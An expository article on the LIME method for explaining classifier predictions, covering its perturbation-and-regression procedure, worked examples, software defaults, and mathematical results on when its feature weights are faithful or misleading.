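# Whether LIME explanations show how a classifier decides, and how machine classification differs from human judgement

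## Classifiers, explanations and what "how the model thinks" can mean

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. The input may be an email, a photograph or a row of figures from a patient's record, and the classes may be spam and not spam, or flu and no flu. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from examples already labelled with the right class. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule down, so people who rely on a classifier often want an explanation of why it gave a particular answer.

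Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME, is a widely known method for producing such accounts. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it with the example of a model that predicts flu. For one patient, LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards flu and "no fatigue" as counting against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction. Concluding that the list also describes how the model arrived at its answer would require much more evidence than the list itself provides.

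### Why nobody can simply read the classifier

A classifier is a mathematical function. It takes an input *x*, coded as *d* numbers, and returns a score for each of *C* classes. The scores are usually scaled to be probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the score for one class at a time, so their *f(x)* is a single number, such as a probability of 0.8 that the patient has flu.

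Some functions of this kind are easy to follow. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions about the input, with a class at the end of each branch. The statistician Breiman (2001) recalled studying delays in Colorado's criminal courts with a tree that predicted a length of time rather than a class. One of its questions was whether a case came from District N, where delays were longer. After showing the tree to the state's judges, he heard one tell another that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

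A random forest consists of perhaps 100 trees, each grown with some randomness. Each tree votes for a class, and the forest chooses the class with the most votes. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, Breiman found that a forest cut the error rate from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4%. But he gave forests an F for interpretability, because tracing how 100 different series of questions combine into one result is hopeless in practice.

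Neural networks present a similar difficulty. A network passes the input through layers of simple arithmetic, and anyone who has the file can print every weight and repeat every step, but those steps are not expressed as reasons. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel separates knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out from knowledge of how the code realises it, and both from knowledge of what happened in one run on particular hardware and data. Having one kind of knowledge does not guarantee having another, so someone with a complete record of a network's run may still be unable to state the rule that took the input to the output. Creel points out that even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch but is easy to check afterwards, so speed is not the obstacle.

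A black box is a system that people can study only through its inputs and outputs, either because its owner keeps the internals secret or because they are open but too complicated to understand. LIME treats every classifier as a black box, even when the weights are available, so it works on any classifier.

### Readable models and post-hoc explanation

One response to opacity is to build a model whose structure serves as its explanation. The other is to train whichever model predicts best, then explain it post hoc, meaning afterwards and with a separate procedure such as LIME. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) treats these as rival schools. The first holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while the second holds that black boxes can be explained too, though perhaps with great difficulty.

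Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposed a strict test of whether a model is readable, called simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The type of model is a poor guide to whether it passes, because a very deep tree or a linear model with thousands of terms may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Even a short formula can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

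Being able to read one part of a model does not make the whole model interpretable. Some neural networks contain an attention mechanism, which computes a weighted sum, and researchers have taken the weights as a record of which words mattered. Madsen and colleagues explain that in older networks of this type, the weights apply to intermediate quantities, which may already mix information from several words. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues more generally that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified by the same standards as post-hoc methods.

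The newest case against post-hoc explanation comes from Guide Labs, a company with a competing product. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a language model trained with interpretability constraints from the start. The paper argues that standard training optimises only for prediction, so nothing ensures that a model will respond in a meaningful way when part of its input is blanked out. Many post-hoc methods, including LIME, depend on that response. The argument seems right, but it shows only that post-hoc explanations come without a guarantee, not that they are wrong. Guide Labs grants that such methods can succeed in principle.

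### What a feature attribution reports

LIME's list is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *a*ᵢ is the contribution of feature *x*ᵢ to the prediction, relative to a baseline input. This definition does not specify what counts as a "contribution", and the common methods define it differently.

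LIME gives the weights of a simple model that it fits to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) explained single classifications with gradients, which give the rate at which the class probability changes for a tiny change in each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input, and multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its actual and baseline values.

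These numbers can differ between methods even when each method is applied correctly. Suppose a function's output is the smaller of two features, both features are 0 in the baseline, and the actual input is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A Shapley calculation, which SHAP is based on, averages over the orders in which the features can be changed. It gives each feature half the credit, because neither can raise the output until the other has risen too. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

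Their example against plain gradients is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though moving *x* from 0 to 2 produces the whole output. A feature's importance depends on which change is being considered, so the zero is correct for small changes near 2 but badly misleading about the effect of removing *x*.

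Lundberg and Lee make a further observation that matters for everything LIME claims. They treat an explanation as a model in its own right. For a simple classifier the best explanation is the classifier itself, while for a complex one the explanation has to be a simpler approximation, because the original is not easy to understand. LIME, SHAP and several other methods all use the same approximation, a sum with one term per feature:

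*g(z′)* = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁*z′*₁ + … + *φ*ₘ*z′*ₘ

Here each *z′*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if absent, and *φ*ᵢ is the number the reader sees. Such a sum usually leaves out some of what the classifier does.

### Convincing, accurate and matching

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers have often confused two standards for judging explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

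An explanation can look convincing yet depend little on what the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produces crisp outlines of the recognised object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the picture at each stage. An explanation of what the network had learned should have changed greatly. Plain gradients did change, but the Guided Backpropagation pictures stayed the same on every network and data set tried. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. A network that could recognise nothing would therefore produce nearly the same outline of a bird as a trained one, though a viewer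 would naturally take the outline to mean that the network had recognised the bird by its shape.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the original comparison needed to rule out confounding factors, and constructed tasks on which guided and plain backpropagation did equally well under a modified check. This weakens the claim that one method is generally better than the other. The original pictures still cannot be evidence about the weights, because they stayed the same when the weights changed.

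Looking at explanations cannot establish that they are faithful, and neither can showing that they help users. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented explanation system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how the classifier decided.

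LIME optimises another standard, local fidelity. This measures how closely the outputs of LIME's simple model, the surrogate, match those of the classifier on altered copies of one input, with the copies closest to the original counting most. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation with this property "locally faithful", which is easily confused with faithfulness in the sense above. Fidelity can be high even if people find the surrogate unconvincing, and computing it doesn't require looking inside the classifier.

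Inferring that two models work the same way because their outputs match requires an extra premise. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this premise as an assumption in the literature that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Stated outright, it is hard to believe. Suppose two programs sort whole numbers into even and odd. One looks up the last digit in a list, while the other divides the entire number by two and checks for a remainder. Each is a perfect surrogate for the other because they agree on every number, even though they work differently.

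Attribution methods often cannot distinguish programs that compute the same outputs in different ways, and this is deliberate. Sundararajan and colleagues make it an axiom, called implementation invariance, that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs must receive identical attributions. They reason that attribution assigns credit for the output to the input, so the details of implementation are irrelevant. The axiom is sensible for their purpose. LIME also satisfies it, at least when it uses the same altered copies of the input for both networks, because the only information it uses about a network is its outputs.

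Trained networks will rarely match each other exactly, as the two programs do, but networks that perform equally well can still differ greatly. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data, and each gave a different picture of the data.

### Three questions inside one

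"How does the model think?" can mean three different questions: which changes to the input would change the output, which internal computation produced the output, and whether that pattern of dependence or that computation resembles what a person does with the same input. "Think" is shorthand here for the decision process. Whether a classifier thinks in any fuller sense remains open.

An explanation can get the first of these right and fail on the others. Suppose a method marks the last digit of 4,718 as the only one that matters for "even". This correctly identifies which changes matter for both programs. It also fits the computation of the program that looks up the last digit, but it misdescribes the program that divides, which uses every digit. Most people would give the same reason, which makes the explanation highly plausible and could lead a reader to conclude that the dividing program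 works as people do.

The same applies to the flu list. If deleting "sneeze" from the record lowers the predicted probability, the list is correct about that change. It does not show whether the model combined the symptoms into something like a general signal of infection or relied on a resemblance to a few patients in its training data. Creel notes that some leading accounts of scientific explanation require knowledge of a system's parts and their interactions, and on those accounts observable inputs and outputs are not enough to explain a system at all.

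Lipton observes that people also explain their decisions after the fact, in words that are unlikely to reveal how their brains work. A feature attribution and a person's stated reasons are therefore both after-the-fact accounts, and they might match even if the processes behind them have little in common.

It would be a mistake to demand perfect explanations, because any explanation that simplifies must lose something, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree, which may vary with the model, the task and even the single input. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs offer one way to measure that degree. They propose that an attribution should predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and that the intervention should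 be of a kind the model met in training. The intervention may change the input, for example by hiding a word, or change a quantity inside the network, but LIME's numbers predict only the effects of changing the input.

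## How LIME produces an explanation

LIME's numbers come from an experiment on the classifier followed by a regression.

Suppose a classifier reads a review and returns the probability that the review is positive. Its rule, which the user does not know, is to return 0.9 if the text contains "good" without "not", 0.1 if it contains both words, and 0.5 if "good" is absent. The review "not good film" therefore gets 0.1, and the user wants to know why.

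### Recoding, altering and querying

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the form of the input the classifier uses from a form people can understand. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. LIME keeps this original form, *x*, and adds a second description, *x′*, a row of ones and zeros. Each position stands for a part of the input that a person would recognise. These parts are words in a text and superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) in an image. A one means the part is present. The review is (1, 1, 1), and removing its first word gives (0, 1, 1), which stands for "good film".

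This step fixes the terms of the explanation before LIME first queries the classifier. However the classifier processes the review, the explanation can only refer to the presence of "not", "good" and "film".

To make a perturbation, or altered copy, LIME picks a random number of parts to keep, then picks that many parts at random. This gives a new row of ones and zeros, *z′*, which LIME converts back into something the classifier can read, *z*, such as a text with words missing or an image with some patches greyed out. It then records the classifier's output, *f(z)*. *LIME* (2016), a blog post that accompanied the method, gives "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie" as perturbations of "I hate this movie". The classifier scores these even though few are sentences anyone would write.

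LIME then fits the regression to the classifier's outputs. It doesn't use the input's true class, so it explains wrong answers the same way as right ones. The running time depends on the number of perturbations and the time per query, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 perturbations. Explaining an image prediction from Inception, a large neural network from Google, took about ten minutes.

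### Weighting by similarity

To make the perturbations closest to the original count most, Ribeiro and colleagues give each one the weight

*π*ₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

Here *D* is a distance between the original and the perturbation, and *σ* is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has distance 0 and weight 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of *σ* and to 0.02 at twice that distance. Only the slightest alterations have much influence when *σ* is small, while all perturbations have nearly equal weight when it is very large.

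For text, *D* is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of numbers. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) points out that the software compares the rows of ones and zeros, so the weight depends only on how many distinct words are missing. Removing any *s* of *d* distinct words gives a distance of 1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*). Removing "not" from "not good film" therefore gives the same distance as removing "film", though to a reader the first change reverses the verdict and the second hardly affects it.

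### Choosing and fitting the surrogate

The general definition of a LIME explanation is

*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*) ]

*G* is a family of models simple enough to show to a person, such as linear models or decision trees, and *g* is one of them. *L* measures how badly *g* reproduces the classifier *f* on the weighted perturbations. *Ω*(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is, for example by the depth of a tree. "Argmin" means the *g* that makes the total as small as possible, which is the surrogate, *ξ*(*x*). A more complicated surrogate can usually match the classifier more closely, so the total includes *Ω* to keep the surrogate readable.

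Ribeiro and colleagues then make specific choices. *G* is the family of linear models, the sums with one term per feature from the previous section, with weights *w*: *g*(*z′*) = *w* · *z′*. In practice there is also a constant term, the intercept. The loss is the weighted squared error:

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) = Σ *π*ₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

The sum runs over all the sampled perturbations. Each term is the squared difference between the classifier's output and the surrogate's, multiplied by the perturbation's similarity weight. *Ω*(*g*) is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* parts and infinite otherwise, so the list can have at most *K* parts.

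Finding the best *K* parts exactly would mean comparing every possible selection, and a text of 100 distinct words has about 17 trillion selections of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. The Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. LIME gradually relaxes the penalty until *K* parts have nonzero weights. It then discards these weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and shows the user new ones fitted to the chosen parts by weighted least squares.

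### Two fits to "not good film"

Three words allow only eight perturbations, counting the unaltered review, so the table can list them all. *K* is at least three here, so LIME keeps all three words in its explanation. For each text, the table gives the outputs of the classifier and two surrogates. One surrogate is fitted to all eight texts with equal weights, and the other only to the full review and the three texts missing a single word.

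| Words left | Classifier | Surrogate from all eight | Surrogate from the nearest four |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good film | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| good film | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| not film | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| not good | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| (nothing) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The fit to all eight has an intercept of 0.7 and weights of −0.4 for "not", 0 for "good" and 0 for "film". The fit to the nearest four has an intercept of 1.3 and weights of −0.8 for "not", −0.4 for "good" and 0 for "film". A user who received the first list would conclude that "good" made no difference, while a user who received the second would conclude that it was a reason for the low score.

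The arithmetic in both lists is correct. With equal weights, LIME measures how much the output changes on average when a word is present rather than absent, across every combination of the other words. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, give a formula for this case, which holds when the kernel is very wide and each part of the input is present with probability one half. A part's weight is then twice the difference between the average output when it is present and the overall average. The overall average here is 0.5. Texts with "not" average 0.3, so the weight of "not" is 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4. Texts with "good" average 0.5, so the weight of "good" is zero.

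"Good" gets a weight of zero, even though removing it from the actual review raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5. Adding "good" lowers the output by 0.4 when "not" is present (from 0.5 to 0.1) and raises it by 0.4 when "not" is absent (from 0.5 to 0.9). Each case accounts for half of the eight texts, so the effects cancel. "Film" also gets zero, but because the classifier ignores it, and the list doesn't show this difference.

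The fit to the nearest four describes the effect of deleting single words from this particular review. Removing "not" raises the output by 0.8, removing "good" raises it by 0.4, and removing "film" leaves it unchanged. The weights are these changes with the sign reversed. The surrogate is badly wrong only when both "not" and "good" are missing, because it then adds the two gains and predicts an impossible probability of 1.3.

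The classifier's rule can be written as one equation:

*f* = 0.5 + 0.4 × good − 0.8 × (not × good)

Each word equals 1 if present and 0 if absent. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one word depends on another, and a sum with one term per word cannot represent it. The fit to all eight texts spreads the −0.8 over the intercept and both words, and the share assigned to "good" happens to cancel its +0.4. The fit to the nearest four assigns the whole −0.8 to each word and raises the intercept to compensate. The eight outputs were enough to recover the rule, but LIME lost the interaction by fitting a linear model to them, and more perturbations would not have recovered it.

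A word's weight is an average effect, but users are likely to read it as the effect of deleting that word. The blog post encourages this reading with an example in which a random forest sorts newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity. The forest gave one post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and LIME gave "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words brought the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The subtraction worked because the forest was roughly linear around that post. It fails for "good" in the fit to all eight texts, where the word's weight is zero but deleting it changes the output.

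Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such disagreements to the assumptions behind each attribution. For LIME, the important assumption is the distribution of perturbations, which determines what counts as local. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report these choices with the result.

### Text, images and tables in the software

The widely used LIME package differs from the 2016 paper in how it selects features and fits the final model. According to its documentation, the default for lists of up to six features is to add them one at a time instead of using the Lasso. For longer lists, the package fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. A shorter paper by Ribeiro and colleagues allows selection by the Lasso, forward selection "or some other method". The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the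 squared weights. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate that this penalty hardly matters with thousands of perturbations and a few dozen words.

For text, the package makes 5,000 perturbations and lists up to ten words. When it removes a word, it removes every occurrence. Users can choose to treat each position separately, which the documentation recommends only for classifiers that use word order. The default kernel width is 25, but the code multiplies the distances by 100, so the effective width is 0.25. The package also multiplies the squared width by 2 in the kernel formula. In a three-word text, a perturbation gets a weight of about 0.76 if it lacks one word, 0.24 if it lacks two, and 0.0003 if it lacks all three.

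For images, the quickshift algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, and the package makes 1,000 perturbations. According to Garreau and Mardaoui, the package departs from the paper in two ways. It fills a missing patch with its own average colour rather than grey, and it decides whether to keep each patch by a separate coin flip. A patch of clear blue sky looks nearly the same when filled with its average colour, so its weight may be close to zero even if the classifier depends on it.

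The coin flips limit how local an explanation can be. In an image with 72 patches, a typical perturbation is missing about half of them, and a sample of 1,000 will almost never include one missing fewer than a quarter. The kernel can give more weight to the less altered images, but only to those already in the sample.

Tables need a different recoding because a patient's age cannot be absent. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, explain that the package divides each numerical column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. For every perturbation, it picks a random bin in each column and draws a value from that bin. The feature is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise. A weight for "age between 38 and 52" therefore compares that range with all other ages. If risk rises steadily with age, the lower risk of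 younger patients and the higher risk of older patients offset each other, so the weight may be small even though age matters a great deal.

The table version also uses a much wider kernel. The squared distance is the number of columns whose bin has changed, and the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With these values, a row with every column in a different bin still has a weight of 0.41, whereas a text with every word removed has a weight near zero. An explanation made with the table defaults therefore describes something closer to the classifier's average behaviour over the data than to its behaviour near one row.

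Other packages have their own defaults. Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, makes 50 perturbations by default. Interpreto, a library for text models, makes 100 and explains the model's raw scores rather than its probabilities. Researchers who report only that they used LIME have therefore not fully described their method.

### What the kernel width changes

In the "not good film" example, the kernel width determines which of the two lists the weights are closer to. If all eight texts occur equally often, a very wide kernel gives the fit to all eight, and the result approaches the fit to the nearest four as the width shrinks towards zero. At the default text width of 0.25, the weights fall in between, at about −0.62 for "not", −0.22 for "good" and −0.01 for "film".

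However, the package does not draw the eight texts equally often. It includes the original once among the 5,000 samples and removes at least one word from every other sample. With the default width, this procedure gives weights of about −0.47 for "not", −0.07 for "good" and +0.14 for "film". When "not" and "good" both remain, "film" has almost always been removed, so the low output of 0.1 occurs almost entirely in texts without "film". The regression therefore gives the presence of "film" a positive weight, even though the classifier ignores the word. The near absence of the original would matter far less in a text of several dozen words.

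Changing the width can change the sign of a word's weight. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the weight of the word "came" in one document was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the word counted against the prediction or for it depending on a setting that most users never change. Garreau and von Luxburg found that for tabular data a weight can be zero at certain widths. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

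Choosing the width at which the surrogate fits best can be misleading, because a close fit is weaker evidence for a surrogate than a poor fit is against it. The package reports *R*², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with 1 for a perfect fit. The fit to all eight texts has an *R*² of 0.5, a useful warning that something is missing. The fit to the nearest four has an *R*² of 1, but only because an intercept and three weights can match any four outputs exactly. According to the documentation of ELI5, another package that includes LIME, a high score may only mean that the perturbations were too easy or the neighbourhood too small to be interesting.

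### Limits that the authors stated

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their choices. The first is that some behaviour cannot be expressed in terms of the chosen parts. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The whole picture is sepia, so greying out one patch leaves all the others sepia. LIME would still return weights for the patches, and if the largest fell on a hat or an old car, a user could easily conclude that the model had recognised the object. A recoding with a feature for colour tone could reveal the rule, but somebody would first have to suspect that tone mattered.

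The second limit is that a classifier may be strongly non-linear even close to the input, so there may be no faithful linear explanation. "Not good film" is a small example. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate matches the classifier on the perturbations and showing the user that estimate. It measures local fidelity, which is different from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

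Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest using the estimate to choose between families of surrogates. A decision tree with two checks would reproduce the example exactly, first checking whether "good" is present and, if so, whether "not" is present too. They left such comparisons to future work because linear explanations had done well in their experiments, including a test in which LIME recovered over 90% of the features that simple classifiers were known to use. In a longer text, each additional interaction would require more branches, and the tree would soon become as hard to read as the classifier.

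## What mathematics shows about LIME's coefficients

Because LIME uses only a classifier's outputs, two programs that compute the same function get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. For example, one program might score "not good film" and its shortened versions with the negation rule from the previous section, while another gets the same scores by looking up each of the eight possible texts in a stored table.

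For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg derived a formula that makes this explicit. As the number of perturbations grows, LIME's coefficients (the weights that the user sees) settle on fixed values, which depend on the classifier *f* only through weighted averages of its outputs. If the kernel is very wide, the coefficient of feature *j* has the same form as in the earlier formula for images:

*β*ⱼ = *p*/(*p* − 1) × (average of *f* when feature *j* stays in its bin − overall average of *f*)

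Here *p* is the number of bins per column, four by default. The formula has no term for how the program computes *f*.

Two classifiers can even disagree on many inputs and still get the same coefficients from LIME. A text of 20 distinct words has 1,048,576 versions that can be made by removing words, and LIME condenses the classifier's outputs into 20 coefficients and an intercept. Many functions lead to the same 21 numbers, including the surrogate itself. If someone used the surrogate as the classifier, LIME would return the same coefficients, apart from the effect of the small ridge penalty.

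Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that classifiers with similar outputs get similar coefficients. For a table with ten columns and default settings, if the outputs of two classifiers never differ by more than 0.01, the distance between their lists of coefficients is at most about 0.14. They see this as a strength, since small errors in the outputs hardly change the explanation. But the result also extends the argument to trained networks. Two networks rarely match exactly, but they sometimes compute nearly the same function in different ways, and LIME will then give them nearly the same coefficients.

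The condition applies to perturbations as well as to real data, which matters when features are correlated. LIME changes each column independently, so its perturbations can combine values that never occur together in the data. Suppose a table records body weight in both kilograms and pounds. A classifier that uses only the kilograms and one that uses only the pounds may agree on every real patient, but they differ on perturbed records whose two weights don't match, which no real patient could have. LIME will therefore credit a different column for each classifier.

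### Classifiers that LIME explains well

An explanation method should at least work on classifiers that are simple enough to understand without it. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) starts with linear functions and a version of LIME for tables, modified to measure distance between actual values instead of counting changed bins. It shows that each of LIME's coefficients is the true coefficient multiplied by a constant, which can differ between features. For the function 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ in a table of ten features, LIME gives about 11.4 to *x*₁, −4.1 to *x*₂ and zero to the other eight.

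LIME thus identifies the right features and gives them the right signs. But it makes *x*₁ look almost three times as important as *x*₂, even though their true coefficients are equally large. This happens because the constant differs between features, depending on where each value lies. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

Their later analysis of LIME's default version for tables gives a simpler constant. LIME multiplies the true coefficient by the difference between the feature's mean in its own bin and the average of its means in the other bins. If a feature raises the output, its LIME coefficient is therefore positive when its value is high and negative when its value is low. The kernel width makes no difference when the function is linear. Apart from sampling noise, LIME gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the classifier ignores,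 even if the classifier is non-linear.

Mardaoui and Garreau obtained a similar result for text. They considered linear classifiers that represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high when the word is frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. LIME's coefficient for a word is then approximately

1.36 × (the word's true coefficient) × (its TF-IDF value)

The 1.36 arises because the software scales each document's TF-IDF values so that their squares add up to one, so removing some words raises the values of the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau estimate that a word's value grows by an average factor of 1.22 over the perturbations that keep it, and 1.15 over those that also keep a second given word. The regression combines these as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

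They derived this for an infinitely wide kernel, so at the default width of 0.25 the support comes from their experiments, which used 5,000 perturbations and closely matched the result. Mardaoui and Garreau also prove how many perturbations are enough to guarantee stable coefficients at any width, but that number includes a factor of exp(10/*ν*²), where *ν* is the kernel width. At the default width, this factor alone exceeds 10⁶⁹.

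LIME also does well on some nonlinear rules. If a text classifier returns 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also tested LIME on a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". All three words received clearly positive coefficients, with the largest for "food", and the other words stayed near zero.

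For images, Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel in a fixed shape is bright. If the whole shape lies in one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape crosses *p* patches and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, or about 1/8 for four patches. LIME still picks out the right patches, but the size of their coefficients depends on where the segmentation algorithm cut the image, because even a sliver of the shape in a second patch halves the coefficient of the first.

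For a linear image classifier, LIME's coefficient for a patch again has an exact formula. It is the sum, over the patch's pixels, of the classifier's coefficient for that pixel times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement value. This led Garreau and Mardaoui to compare LIME with integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input. They added up the integrated gradients within each patch and compared the top five patches with LIME's. They measured overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

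The overlap was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer, which classified only 35% of its small test images correctly. It fell to 0.71 for a 12-layer network and to 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large network that classifies photographs. An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists typically share two or three patches out of five, and is still far more than the 0.05 expected by chance. However, this resemblance has been observed in experiments, not proved, and it is weakest for the kind of network that people most want explained. The link disappears for random forests because their output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients gives every patch zero.

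### Missing features and misplaced credit

The constant for linear functions can also be zero, in which case LIME gives a coefficient of zero to a feature that the classifier uses. For example, suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10. With four bins, a value of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which has a mean of 2.5. The other bins have means of −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, which average −0.83. The difference is 3.33, so LIME's coefficient is 3.33 times the true one. With five bins, the same value falls in the bin from −2 to 2. That bin's mean and the average of the other four means are both 0, so LIME's coefficient is zero however large the true one is.

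When Garreau and von Luxburg made this change on a linear classifier with ten such columns, every coefficient fell to nearly zero. A zero is defensible if it means that a middling value neither raises nor lowers the output compared with the rest of the data. But most users would probably conclude that the classifier ignored the column.

The kernel width can have the same effect in the modified version of LIME. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the width from 1 to 0.53 in the example with 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, *x*₂ disappeared from the explanation while *x*₁ remained. This cannot happen with a linear classifier in the default version.

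Binning also means that two patients who share a bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, because LIME's perturbations for tables depend only on which bins the input falls in. The classifier may give these patients quite different scores, and the surrogate cannot match both because it makes the same prediction for each. Two nearly identical patients on opposite sides of a bin boundary may get very different explanations.

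LIME makes a less obvious error with decision trees. Suppose a tree returns 1 for patients whose age and blood pressure both lie in the third quarter of the data, and 0 for everyone else. If a patient's age is in that band but her blood pressure is in the lowest quarter, the tree returns 0 for her and would do so at any age. Yet in a table with only these two columns, the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derived for LIME's default settings gives her age a coefficient of 0.23, compared with 0.32 for a patient inside both bands. Her blood pressure, which keeps the score at zero, gets −0.11.

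Age gets a nonzero coefficient because LIME changes blood pressure too. Some perturbations move her blood pressure into the right band, and the tree then returns 1 only if her age has not changed. LIME's distance for tabular data counts only how many features changed bins, so a jump across the whole range of blood pressure counts the same as a step into the next bin. The 0.23 is correct as an average over patients with other blood pressures, but it does not explain this patient's score.

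### Why no explanation fits every neighbourhood

These errors depend on LIME's settings, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that no choice of settings can work everywhere. They first show that eight attribution methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the classifier around one input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

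Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns any class of simple models *G*, such as the linear ones. When a model in *G* approximates the classifier *f*, it has a largest error over all possible inputs. Let *d*(*f*, *G*) be the smallest of these largest errors across the models in *G*. Under the theorem, even an explanation that is accurate in its own neighbourhood has an error of at least *d*(*f*, *G*) in some other neighbourhood.

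The proof is that the explanation is itself a model in *G*, so its error must be at least *d*(*f*, *G*) on some input, and therefore somewhere in any neighbourhood that contains that input. For example, let *f*(*x*) = *x*² for *x* between −1 and 1. The straight line with the smallest maximum error is the constant 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at both ends and in the middle, so *d*(*f*, *G*) is 0.5. An explanation made very close to *x* = 0 would be the flat line at 0, which is almost perfect there but wrong by 1 at either end.

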